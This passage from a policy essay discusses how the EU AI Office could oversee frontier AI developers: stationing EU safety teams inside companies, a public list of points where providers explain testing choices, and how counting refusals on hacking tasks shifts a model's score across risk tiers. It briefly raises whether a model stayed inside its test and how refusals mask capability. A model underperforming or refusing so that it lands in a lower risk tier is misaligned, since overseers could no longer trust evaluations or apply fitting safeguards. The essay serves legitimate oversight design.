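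Hungary has proposed going further by putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to Martino Lena. These officials would have some clear advantages over independent evaluators. The company would not choose them, they would not need its goodwill to win another contract, and they could presumably report sensitive evidence directly to the AI Office.

The proposal's most immediate problem is staffing. Stationing two officials at each of ten companies would take 20 people, more than half of the current safety unit. These would be the AI Office's most experienced testers, so less experienced colleagues would have to do the remaining work in Brussels. Many of the companies are based in the United States, where the EU would probably need at least the company's consent to station officials permanently. The Commission's existing powers of access are for evaluating a particular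 model, so a permanent presence might require a change in the law.

The American nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants and limits how long each one can stay, which is a useful precedent for placing officials at AI companies. But nuclear inspectors can compare what they see with detailed technical requirements for the plant. Working on site would give an official at an AI company better evidence, but the Code names no tests, so the official would still often have to decide personally whether an evaluation was good enough.

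### A public list of developers' choices

Martino Lena proposes a taxonomy, a public list of the points where providers must explain their judgments, to make the standard clearer without adding inspectors. The list could follow the Code's stages, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release.

The AI Office could look for patterns in the providers' explanations. If nine stopped testing when scores levelled off and one stopped when its launch date arrived, the AI Office would know which provider to question first. This would need far fewer people than embedded evaluation. Martino Lena also argues that more experts alone would not solve the problem, because they would still be grading companies against standards the companies had set.

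The AI Office cannot verify a written explanation from the document alone, though. If a company said it stopped testing because scores had levelled off, the AI Office would still have to see the scores. Martino Lena accepts that access is also necessary. The taxonomy would therefore improve the checks that rely on documents but could not replace the others.

Companies would also prepare careful answers for every point on the list and might give less thought to choices that the AI Office had not anticipated. For instance, a list written before July 2026 might well have included a question about how a company scores refusals but none about how it knows that a model stayed inside the test. The same small staff at the AI Office would have to revise the list often. The duty would also have to wait for the next version of the Code.

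Testing may help settle some choices that look like value judgments. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 35 and refuses 25. Its score is 40% if the provider counts refusals as failures and 65% if it counts them as successes, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. If the next risk tier starts at 50%, this choice determines which safeguards the model needs. The provider could also retrain the model to stop refusing and run those 25 tasks again. The score would be 45% if the model then solved 5 of them and 60% if it solved 20. The AI Office could start by asking every provider for both scores, then require the extra test from those whose two scores fall in different tiers.
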